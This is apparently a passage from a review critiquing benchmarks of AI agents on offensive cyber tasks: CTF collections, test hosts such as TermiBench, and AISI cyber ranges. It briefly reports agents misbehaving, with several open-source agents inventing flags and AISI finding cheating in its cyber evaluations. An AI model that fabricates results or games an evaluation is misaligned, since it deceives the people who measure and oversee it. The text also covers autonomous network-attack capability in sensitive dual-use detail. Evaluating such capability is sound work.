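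Unlike the trained agents, ReAct had not trained on any of the six networks, so it had never learned that a particular address was worth attacking. It chooses each step from a prompt that contains the current addresses and its last ten actions. Its 95.1 percent shows that a pretrained model can handle arbitrary addresses, but doesn't show whether a skill learned on particular networks carries over to a new one. LLM-BERT tests that more closely. Its smaller models trained on records of ReAct's actions on five of the networks, and it kept nearly all of its success on the sixth.

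ReAct won 250 of 263 runs. The standard error of that success rate is about 1.3 points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 92 to 98 percent. Ondřej and colleagues report a margin of ±22 points and interpret it as a sign of instability, but 22 points is the standard deviation of individual wins and losses at this success rate. The 92 to 98 percent range applies only to this network, and ReAct's success varied considerably across the other five.

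The agents were not tested under equal conditions. MAML and Reptile practised on the sixth network, and MAML played 150 runs there before its test. The DDQN received a list of every possible action at the start, and the conceptual agent had hand-written rules that removed pointless actions. ReAct needed much more computation per step. Ondřej and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to any single component. They also tested only one unseen set of addresses.

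NetSecGame also leaves out most of what makes a shell difficult to use. To exploit a service, the agent names a source, a target and the service, and the simulator carries out the attack in one step. The agent doesn't have to find exploit code, install a library or keep a remote shell open. After each action, it receives a structured list of what it knows, rather than scanner output that it could misread. The experiment can therefore test whether an agent plans around unfamiliar addresses, but not whether it could carry out the plan on a real machine.

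Even so, ReAct had trouble with this simple interface. In 12 of its 13 losses, it kept proposing invalid actions until it reached the limit on them.

### Randomized containers in CTF-Dojo

CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 containerized tasks from Zhuo and colleagues, varies conditions closer to those of a real attack. It can rebuild a task before each attempt with different port numbers, file paths, timestamps and installed packages. It can also add distractor code that does nothing and, for some tasks, generate a new flag.

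Zhuo and colleagues counted how many tasks Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 each solved within four attempts, both with fixed settings and with randomized ones.

| Model | Fixed settings | Randomized settings | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 169 tasks | 211 tasks | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 156 tasks | 217 tasks | 39% |

Measured over all 658 tasks, Qwen3-Coder gained 6.4 percentage points and DeepSeek-V3 gained 9.3, both more than sampling error would normally produce. The drop $p - q$ is therefore negative for both models, and neither was brittle by this measure.

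Zhuo and colleagues conclude that varied settings prevent "brittle overfitting to environment artifacts" and encourage strategies that transfer better. This is a weak explanation of these counts, because overfitting happens when a model learns from examples, and neither model was being trained during the comparison. A model might have learned to expect default ports and paths before the experiment, but then randomized settings should have made the tasks harder.

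The CTF-Dojo paper offers another explanation. The language model that packaged the tasks sometimes made mistakes. A mistake that makes a task unsolvable affects every attempt if the settings are fixed, but if they are randomized, a later attempt may get a setup that works.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose each setup works with probability $v$, and the model solves a task in a working setup with probability $s$. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

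$$\text{fixed: } v\,[1-(1-s)^k] \qquad \text{randomized: } 1-(1-vs)^k$$

With $v = 0.7$ and $s = 0.5$, both formulas give 35 percent for a single attempt. With four attempts, the fixed settings give about 66 percent and the randomized settings about 82 percent. This relative gain of 25 percent matches Qwen3-Coder's, even though the model's ability is identical in both conditions. The same effect occurs if some setups are merely harder than others. Varying the setup between attempts raises the score because a task counts as solved after one success.

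Faults or obstacles in the fixed setup could explain the whole gain only if they affected at least 42 tasks for Qwen3-Coder and 61 for DeepSeek-V3, or 6 to 9 percent of the collection. Zhuo and colleagues report that 98 percent of the tasks passed their automatic checks, but this doesn't rule out that many faulty tasks, because the checks established only that the container started and that its service answered on the right port. The researchers also tried the programs by hand in a tenth of the tasks. Unlike Honarvar and colleagues, they did not run a known solution on every task, so a missing file or an unsuitable library could have gone unnoticed.

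The gap between the conditions widened with more attempts, as the formulas predict. But the randomized settings were already ahead after one attempt, where the formulas predict no difference. Faulty setups therefore may not fully explain the gap, unless rebuilding a container also tended to remove faults.

A better test would run a working solution in every setup and exclude the setups where it fails. If the gain then disappeared, faulty setups had caused it. Comparing four attempts in one randomized setup with four attempts in different ones would show how much of any remaining gain comes from variety. The success rate per attempt would also be more informative than the number of tasks solved at least once, because the measure of brittleness uses that rate as $p$ or $q$.

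### Training on 486 successful runs

CTF-Dojo is mainly meant to produce training examples. Zhuo and colleagues collected 1,006 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3. They kept at most two per task so that easy tasks would not dominate, which left 486 runs from 274 tasks. Some of the original runs had help from write-ups, solutions that competitors publish after a contest. The researchers removed the write-ups from the records before training.

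They then trained three sizes of Qwen3 to imitate these runs and tested the models on 323 tasks from three other collections, including NYU CTF Bench, which contains university-level tasks. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 5.6 |
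| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 9.9 |

For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 65.9 to 83.5 percent on InterCode, from 4.7 to 10.4 percent on NYU CTF Bench, and from 5.0 to 17.5 percent on Cybench, or from about two to about seven of Cybench's 40 tasks. About half of the additional successes came from InterCode, which has only 91 of the 323 tasks.

Zhuo and colleagues had removed the test tasks from the training collection, so the trained models did learn something that helped on new tasks, but it is less clear what. The training runs and the tests used the same scaffold, with the same commands and a limit of 40 turns. Some of the gain may come from learning to use these commands properly, which small models often fail to do, and some from learning how to attack particular kinds of task.

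Cyber-Zero, an earlier set of models, was trained on 9,464 synthetic runs that never took place in a real environment. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.4 percent on the same tests, slightly more than the model trained on CTF-Dojo. Models can therefore improve this much without training on runs from working containers, though such runs may reduce the number of examples needed.

Zhuo and colleagues compared fixed and randomized containers only while collecting runs, so their training results also don't show whether randomized settings make a model less brittle. To find out, they would have to train one model on runs from fixed containers and another on the same number of runs from randomized ones, then test both on tasks with unfamiliar ports and paths.

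## Simplified test hosts compared with realistic ones

Even with randomized ports and paths, the agent faces a target built to be broken into. Real machines usually run several services, possibly none of them exploitable, and nobody tells the tester where to start.

### What a tidy test leaves out

Additional services use up the agent's budget. Suppose a host runs $n$ services, one of which is vulnerable, and the agent can afford to examine $b$ of them properly. If it chooses services at random and would succeed with probability $p$ on the vulnerable service alone, its success rate on the whole host is

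$$q = p \times \min(1,\ b/n)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $b = 4$, the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a host with one service and 40 percent of the time on a host with eight, even though it is equally skilled at exploitation in both cases. The success rate would drop less for an agent that can recognize promising services, and it wouldn't drop at all for one that can examine all eight.

Simplified tests also guarantee that a vulnerability exists. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption a "presumption of guilt". An agent that can count on a flaw has good reason to keep trying after each failure, but on a real host, which may have no flaw, it may do better to move on.

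The guarantee also hides false alarms. Suppose an agent detects 80 percent of vulnerable services and wrongly reports a flaw in 10 percent of sound ones. If every service in the test is vulnerable, all its reports are correct. On a network with 100 services, five of them vulnerable, it would make about 4 correct reports and 9.5 false ones, so only about 30 percent would be correct. False claims also occur in practice. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of 13 open-source agents invented a flag on at least one XBOW task.

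Some tests name the vulnerable service and its version, or describe the route to the flag. The agent then needs no reconnaissance, and it can't waste its budget on an exploit for the wrong program.

However, a simplified host can also be harder to attack than a realistic one. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) describe their early experiment on a practice machine with several vulnerabilities. The models always took the same easy routes, so the researchers replaced the machine with a set of machines that each had one type of vulnerability. An attacker needs only one way in, and a neglected company server may also have several.

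### TermiBench's 510 hosts

Mai and colleagues built TermiBench, a benchmark that adds other services and requires the agent to work out how to get in. It has 30 remote code execution vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2025, in 25 services. The agent receives only the range of network addresses that contains the target. It succeeds if it obtains a shell on the target, and Mai and colleagues separately record whether the shell has root access.

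The simplest 30 hosts each run only one vulnerable service. The other 480 also run one, three, five or seven benign services, with 120 hosts at each level. Mai and colleagues drew these benign services, which have no planted vulnerability, at random from the 14 most common applications in a large internet survey. They stopped at seven because most home computing environments run no more than that, though a company server might run more.

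TermiBench removes only some of the simplifications. Every host still has a vulnerable service, so an agent that never gives up has an advantage it would lose on a well-maintained machine.

Mai and colleagues tested three agents on 230 of the hosts, including all 30 without benign services and a random 50 from each of the other levels. Each agent had five attempts per host, and a host counted as a success if any attempt succeeded. An automated version of PentestGPT obtained no shells with any of four models. Depending on the model, VulnBot obtained shells on 3 to 15 hosts and TermiAgent on 91 to 131. In a separate test of small models, TermiAgent obtained shells on 137 hosts with Qwen3-4B.

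These scores count a host as compromised if any of five attempts succeeds, which makes the agents look more dependable than they are. An agent with an independent 15 percent chance of success on every attempt would compromise about 56 percent of the hosts, which is TermiAgent's score with DeepSeek-V3. On a monitored network, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

The table shows how many hosts the agents took at each level.

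| Benign services | Hosts | VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | TermiAgent, GPT-5 | TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 2 (7%) | 17 (57%) | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) |
| 1 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 31 (62%) | 21 (42%) | 20 (40%) |
| 3 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 30 (60%) | 21 (42%) | 21 (42%) |
| 5 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 26 (52%) | 17 (34%) | 29 (58%) |
| 7 | 50 | 2 (4%) | 24 (48%) | 23 (46%) | 36 (72%) |
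| Total | 230 | 15 (7%) | 128 (56%) | 91 (40%) | 118 (51%) |

The table omits TermiAgent's highest score in the main comparison, 131 with Qwen3-8B, because the published counts for the five levels add up to only 111. One of these figures is probably a misprint.

### Whether clutter causes the failures

Mai and colleagues attribute part of VulnBot's poor performance to benign services. They point out that 21 of its 27 successes across all four models came on hosts with at most three such services. These hosts made up 57 percent of the sample, so VulnBot had a higher success rate on them, about 4 percent compared with 1.5 percent on hosts with more benign services.

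But VulnBot usually failed even on hosts that ran only the vulnerable service. With DeepSeek-V3 it compromised 2 of these 30 hosts, and its success rate on them across the four models was 5 percent. Clutter could have lowered that rate by a few percentage points at most, so it can explain very few of VulnBot's failures.

PentestGPT's result of zero is even weaker evidence about the effect of clutter, because many of its scan commands contain unfilled placeholders and would fail no matter how many services the target ran.

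TermiAgent succeeds often enough for clutter to have a visible effect, but the direction of that effect differed between models. With DeepSeek-V3, its success rate was 9 percentage points lower on hosts with seven benign services than on hosts with none. The 95 percent range for this drop is about −14 to 31 points, so there may be no real drop. With Qwen3-30B, the success rate was 32 points higher on the hosts with seven services, with a 95 percent range of roughly 10 to 54. With GPT-5, it was 16 points higher, although that could easily be chance.

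Each level used a different set of hosts, which complicates the comparison. The simplest level has one host for each vulnerability, while a random 50 from a group of 120 may include an easy vulnerability four times and miss a hard one. Suppose each vulnerability appears on four of the 120 hosts, Qwen3-30B can always exploit 12 of the 30 vulnerabilities, and clutter makes no difference. A random 50 would then usually include between 15 and 25 hosts that Qwen3-30B can compromise. It compromised 36 of the hosts with seven benign services, so sampling alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives a range of 23 to 34, which includes all four of its results on cluttered hosts.

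TermiAgent may also have gotten in through some of the benign services, for example with a default password. Mai and colleagues describe these services as free of vulnerabilities, but a shell obtained through one would still meet their definition of success. Checking which service each shell came from would settle this. The effect of clutter would be easier to measure if the agents attempted the same vulnerabilities at every level.

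TermiAgent normally shows the model only the memory records relevant to the service it is attacking. When Mai and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B the entire record instead, TermiAgent no longer compromised 79 of the 118 hosts it had compromised before. Nearly 20 of these failures were on hosts with seven benign services, more than at any other number of benign services. They take this as a sign that memory selection is critical on hosts running many services.

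The proportions don't support that reading. Of the hosts TermiAgent had taken, it lost just over half of the 36 with seven benign services and about 72 percent of the other 82. Irrelevant records do seem to hurt the agent badly, but it can produce plenty of them while attacking a single service.

### The effect of hints and ready-made exploits

Hints explain more of VulnBot's weakness. Mai and colleagues also tested the agents on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 CTF-style tasks whose instructions often include the entry point or the attack steps. They then reduced the instructions to the network range and the goal of finding the flag. The tasks stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between levels of clutter.

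| Agent and model | With hints | Without hints | Drop | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TermiAgent, DeepSeek-V3 | 15 of 33 | 8 of 33 | 21 points | 53% |
| TermiAgent, Qwen3-30B | 15 of 33 | 10 of 33 | 15 | 67% |
| VulnBot, DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 33 | 3 of 33 | 18 | 33% |
| VulnBot, Qwen3-30B | 7 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 15 | 29% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that VulnBot's design depends on the hints, while TermiAgent can manage without them. VulnBot did keep a smaller share of its successes without hints, but both agents' success rates fell by about the same number of percentage points. VulnBot had fewer successes to begin with, so losing five or six tasks removed a larger fraction of its score. With so few tasks, this is weak evidence that VulnBot depends more heavily on hints.

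VulnBot with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 27 to 9 percent success when the hints were removed. It had a similar success rate, 7 percent, on TermiBench's simplest hosts, which run no benign services, so the hints could account for most of the gap between the two benchmarks on those hosts. The comparison is approximate because the tasks and goals also differ.

TermiAgent shows the opposite pattern. With DeepSeek-V3, it solved 24 percent of the AutoPenBench tasks without hints but took control of 57 percent of the simplest hosts in TermiBench, the supposedly more realistic benchmark. TermiBench was easier for it because every host has a documented flaw that allows remote code execution, the kind of flaw TermiAgent's packaged exploits cover. AutoPenBench includes cryptography puzzles, none of which TermiAgent solved.

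Without its packaged exploits, TermiAgent still compromised far more hosts with Qwen3-30B than VulnBot's 5, so a lack of ready exploits can't explain the whole difference. The test may understate how much ready exploits matter, because TermiAgent apparently still had access to its manuals for 1,077 Metasploit exploits.

TermiAgent lost 35 hosts without packaged exploits and 79 without memory selection. These losses total 114, one more than the 113-host gap between the agents. However, some hosts may appear in both counts, so the totals don't establish that these two features explain the whole gap. Removing both features at once would show how much of TermiAgent's advantage remains.

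The ranking of models suggests that TermiBench scores depend heavily on the scaffold and its supply of exploits. TermiAgent compromised 137 hosts with Qwen3-4B, which can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, but only 91 with GPT-5. GPT-5 refused in 11 of 1,150 attempts, so refusals don't explain its low score. With hints, GPT-5 solved 22 of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks in the benchmark's own simple agent but only 11 in TermiAgent.

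Mai and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 had seen AutoPenBench's solutions in training, because its knowledge ends at about the time of the benchmark's release. This is uncertain, since they put the end of its knowledge at 30 September 2024, four days before the 4 October date that Happe and Cito list for the first version of the AutoPenBench paper. GPT-5 may also work better in an agent that restricts it less. The simple agent performed best on AutoPenBench's simplified tasks, but it never attempted TermiBench's more realistic ones because its design is tied to AutoPenBench.

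### Forty web tasks on one machine

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) puts 40 web CTF tasks on one virtual machine, each in its own container and on its own port. The tasks come from competitions and existing collections such as NYU CTF Bench. The agent must discover for itself which services exist and what is wrong with them.

| Model | Correct flags, out of 40 | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
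| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 2 |

These scores of 12.5 to 27.5 percent are low, but there are no scores for the same tasks in isolation. We have $q$ but not $p$, and the tasks may simply be hard. The scores are also harder to interpret because an appendix reports that GPT-5.2 solved between 22 and 25 of the 40 targets (55 to 62.5 percent) under three different budgets. A change in budget seems unlikely to triple the score, so the appendix and the main results probably count success differently.

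The scaffold also largely decides which targets the agents work on. One agent scans the machine and queues every port it finds. The scaffold then assigns each port to a team of agents, which works only on that port. After the scan, each team has a task close to an ordinary isolated one.

The agents spent most of their effort on ports they never solved, which raises the question of when to give up. In one of the appendix's settings, GPT-5.2 could use up to ten agents in succession on each port. It used 152 in total, about 122 of them on the 15 ports it never solved. Rani and colleagues conclude that additional agents mostly prolong failure. The counts overstate this, because a team stops as soon as it finds a flag, so unsolved ports use more agents even if every agent is equally capable.

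Each of the 40 services in CTFExplorer has a flag, so an agent that gives up on a port always loses a possible point. On a real machine, most services would have nothing to find, and an agent that gave up early would usually be right. CTFExplorer therefore rewards persistence more than an ordinary penetration test would. A mixture of vulnerable and secure services would better test an agent's judgement.

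Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* provides a closer comparison with isolated tasks, based on a study that the security lab ran with the cloud security company Wiz. The agents first received each of ten websites separately and had to find its vulnerability. Later, they received only the domain that hosted all ten. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the second half of 2025.

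The agents solved nine tasks when they knew the target. In the broader search they found several of the nine flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Irregular explains that agents without a defined starting point jumped between subdomains, tested superficial problems and were less likely to investigate any one site in depth.

This is better evidence than the TermiBench results that breadth matters, because the vulnerabilities were the same in both conditions. But the effect was moderate. The search still cost only $1 to $10 per flag, and with a larger budget the agents might have found some of the missing flags. Assigning each site to a separate agent, as CTFExplorer's scaffold does with ports, might also remove much of the difference.

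PACEbench mixes vulnerable machines with fully patched ones running common applications such as WordPress, and doesn't reveal how many are vulnerable. Liu and colleagues tested seven models on it, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, and report that performance fell considerably when there were several hosts. The agents had 80 steps for a single host and 150 for a group, which would be 50 per host in a group of three, so some of the fall may come from having fewer steps for each host.

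PACEbench could help separate these causes, because some of its groups contain only vulnerable machines and others include patched ones. If group sizes and step limits were equal, comparing results on the two kinds of group would show how much the patched machines lower the agent's performance. But PACEbench has only seven group tasks, too few for a precise estimate.

### How CTF tasks differ from practitioners' work

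Tests also differ from real assignments in scale. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on hacking agents, published between 2023 and May 2025, which describe 18 prototypes. All but two of the test collections gave the agent individual hosts as targets, and half of the collections had 15 tasks or fewer. The step limits stated in the papers ranged from 15 to 60, which leaves little room for exploring an unfamiliar machine.

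The choice of tasks is another problem, because CTF collections often include reverse engineering (working out how a compiled program functions), forensics and writing new exploits. Happe and Cito note that these skills matter more to security researchers than to penetration testers, who mostly look for configuration mistakes and use known vulnerabilities. Companies also usually leave forensics to other specialists. An agent's score on a CTF collection could therefore depend on skills that a penetration test rarely requires.

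Many real assignments start from an assumed breach, where the tester already has access to the company's network and has to combine several small weaknesses to get further. CTF tasks may cover each weakness separately, but they then don't test whether the tester can choose the next step or use what they found earlier.

Happe and Cito also describe how real systems react and change during an attack. An exploit may work only some of the time and crash the target when it fails, which removes a machine the tester needed for the next step. Users log in, scheduled jobs run and security software may intervene. Some attacks depend on this activity, as when a tester has to wait until an employee uses a service before capturing their login details.

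TermiBench deals with some of these objections. Its hosts have the kind of documented flaws that practitioners exploit, and the agent's goal is to take control of the machine. But no staff use the benign services, and the test ends when the agent gets a shell, so it never has to use that shell to attack another machine.

Simple tests make it easier to compare two agents or work out why one failed, which is hard when a target crashes at random or has dozens of undocumented ways in. Happe and Cito acknowledge that clean tests give more stable results, but recommend realistic problems with several linked steps. They suggest tracking the steps separately, so that a failed run still shows how far the agent got. They also recommend varying names, passwords and file paths between tests, since public tasks eventually end up in training data.

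CTF tasks may predict real performance better for people than for models. Happe and Cito cite research showing that people can apply techniques learned in CTF exercises to real penetration tests. Those people could also draw on ordinary experience of computers and workplaces, so the finding does not show that a model's CTF score carries over in the same way. Deng and colleagues are also cautious about their own agent's results, which they treat as measures of specific technical abilities.

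## Results in large simulated networks and on live systems

Cyber ranges address one of Happe and Cito's objections because they require an agent to link many steps and use what it finds on one machine to attack the next. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run successive models on the same ranges, so its results also show how quickly scores have changed.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

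In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two AISI ranges. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a network of computers that run physical equipment.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which reuses AISI's results on The Last Ones, describes a simple scaffold that gave the model bash and Python tools and replaced older turns with a summary when the history got too long. The scaffold told the model whether it had completed the whole task but gave no sign of partial progress. On a live network, an agent would have to judge for itself whether it had finished.

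Newer models are covered in two later AISI posts, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Model | Token limit | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 steps on average |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 steps on average, no full completion |
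| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 100 million | 22 steps on average, 3 of 10 runs complete |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 100 million | 6 of 10 runs complete |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 3 of 10 runs complete |

Folkerts and colleagues found that the number of steps completed grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off, so at least some runs stopped because they ran out of tokens while the agent was still making progress. Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, the other 16 steps it needed to finish would take roughly a further 400-fold increase. Mythos Preview, however, completed the range within the old token limit.

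Step counts also make partial runs look closer to completion than they are. The best run in the March study completed 22 of 32 steps. Folkerts and colleagues estimate that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 for all 32. On that estimate, the last ten steps take an expert an average of about 48 minutes each, compared with 16 minutes for the first 22. AISI later estimated 20 hours for the whole range.

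The newer version of Mythos Preview finished twice as many runs as the April version, but each version had only ten runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. If both versions had the same success rate, a gap of at least this size would occur in about 37 percent of such comparisons.

The same models are close to perfect on the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of isolated tasks, each of which would take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Other isolated tasks still cause failures. The April version of Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded 73 percent of the time on AISI's expert-level CTF tasks. Next to the six long tasks, the results on The Last Ones may suggest that the agents lose a large part of their ability on a network, but the length of the attack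 could account for the difference. If each step succeeds with probability $r$, after any retries, and one failed step ends the run, the chance of completing all 32 steps is

$$r^{32}$$

A per-step success rate of $r = 0.984$ gives a completion rate of 60 percent, and $r = 0.963$ gives 30 percent. An agent with either success rate would look nearly perfect if each step were tested separately. A low completion rate on a range is therefore evidence of brittleness only if the individual steps also become less reliable.

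### Where the runs stopped

In the March study, the most recent models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of Cooling Tower's seven steps, and no run got past the third.

AISI found that the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of the Cooling Tower range, so it cautions against reading this failure as a weakness in attacking industrial systems. In May, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so it could handle the simulated industrial equipment when it reached it.

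Hung programs were still interrupting agents in spring 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research institute RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a set of CTF tasks. It solved every one in under an hour, but a person sometimes had to help it get past a hung process. An agent working alone on a range would have to notice and fix the hang itself, or lose the time.

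### Zero Energy, a network without a planted route

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Agents therefore have no guarantee that a way in exists. Deng and colleagues see that guarantee as the main difference between CTF tasks and real targets.

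The network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate systems, management and research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network's defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated administrator workstation and protective software on the machines. The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no company account. It has to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the password for the research domain's built-in administrator.

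Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent for its true success rate. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an infrastructure fault cut another short, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

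| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, says the agents tested hypotheses about the hardened services and "built or repaired their own tools", drawing on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges. These agents could evidently get past some missing or broken tools that would have stopped a weaker model.

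However, a mistake in a router's configuration gave the agents an unintended head start. They could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, so they in effect began from an assumed breach, though without login details. AISI plans to correct the mistake and to test agents from both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the head start helped.

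AISI also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. This removed an obstacle that attackers would face at some real companies.

Evaluators also need to check completed runs for shortcuts. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. Cheating is particularly hard to identify on a range without a planted route, because an unexpected path might be either a legitimate discovery or a fault in the simulation.

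### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a wider variety of targets. The first part of the benchmark has 15 real web applications, including WordPress and GeoServer, with 110 known vulnerabilities. The researchers added 36 of these and placed them behind realistic sequences of pages, so an agent has to explore the application to find them.

The second part has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 of them lie on an attack route, and the other 113 are decoys. TermiBench, by comparison, added at most seven benign services to a vulnerable host.

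Liu and colleagues tested six models, running each in its developer's own scaffold if there was one and in Claude Code otherwise. Every agent had the Kali Linux tools, some additional tools and short instructions for using them. Agents could take up to 150 steps on a web application and 500 on a network, with a two-hour limit for either. Each agent attempted every target three times, starting with only a web address or the address of an entry point.

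| Model | Web flaws, average run | Web flaws, any of three runs | Network targets, average run | Network targets, any of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.6% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

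The network figures for Opus 4.7 leave out 12 runs that ended because the model refused to continue.

These rates are far below what the same models achieve on CTF tasks. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on AISI's hardest CTF tasks, according to Digital Today, but found only 16.1 percent of the web flaws in AgentCyberRange. Much of the gap arises because an agent solves a CTF task once it finds one way to the flag, whereas AgentCyberRange scores agents on the share of all flaws they find, and each application has about seven. An agent that found one flaw in each of the 15 applications would score 13.6 percent.

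Over its three runs, GPT-5.5 found at least one listed flaw in 12 of the 15 applications, or 80 percent. That is the more relevant figure for an attacker who needs only one way in, though some of the flaws would not be enough to take control. The score also excludes flaws that aren't on the list, including a previously unknown vulnerability in ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image workflows.

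### Deep pages, decoys and unused passwords

Liu and colleagues blame the web failures mainly on insufficient exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35 percent of the flaws that were two interactions away from the starting page but only 11 percent of those that were six away. It was also the only model that visibly used programs for discovering hidden addresses. The others mostly sent individual requests, although all six had the same tools and instructions.

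Poor exploration explains only part of the agent's failures. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the address and type of every flaw, its score rose only to 33.0 percent. The step limit may explain some of the remaining shortfall, since 150 steps divided among seven flaws leaves about 20 for each.

On the simulated networks, agents spent many steps on decoys and failed to use what they had already gained. In one network, the agent has to break into a company wiki, search it for passwords, use them to read the source code of another application, and find a flaw in that code. Agents took over the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they never found the remaining steps. The specialized agent PentestGPT v2 failed at the same point with the same budget.

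The choice of exploit also made a difference between runs. GPT-5.5 failed in one run when it attacked a vulnerable message server with Metasploit, but succeeded in another when it wrote its own exploit for the same server. The model could overcome the problem, but not reliably, so a single run would have understated or overstated its ability.

The two-hour limit probably hurt some agents too. GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes on the network tasks, so most of its runs must have come close to the limit. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time with no time limit, but its fastest solution took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so it would have scored zero on that range under AgentCyberRange's limit.

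Results for a newer model also vary greatly with the type of test. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once. It averaged 59 percent on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks including recovery from failed steps, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the challenges rated easy, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category.

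### The missing defenders

No one defends the network in The Last Ones or Cooling Tower. AISI describes both as small networks where the attacker already has initial access. They also lack ordinary defensive software, and the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy adds automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI system investigates alerts or shuts the attacker out.

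This matters because agents on ranges can try things almost without limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that a defender has a 1 percent chance of noticing each conspicuous action and ends the attack on noticing one. An agent that needs 20 such actions would go undetected about 82 percent of the time, and one that needs 200 about 13 percent. On an undefended range, both could get the same score.

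Several networks in AgentCyberRange have antivirus software or honeypots, and in some an AI agent defends the network by reacting to repeated failed logins or noisy scans. Liu and colleagues found that agents could often adapt when antivirus software removed their code, but they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The benchmark scores agents by how many machines they take over, so an alert doesn't lower the score unless the defender acts on it.

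Sperisen and colleagues argue that tests need active defenders because passive targets are nearly too easy for current models. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent's success rate would therefore be harder to compare across laboratories that use different defenders.

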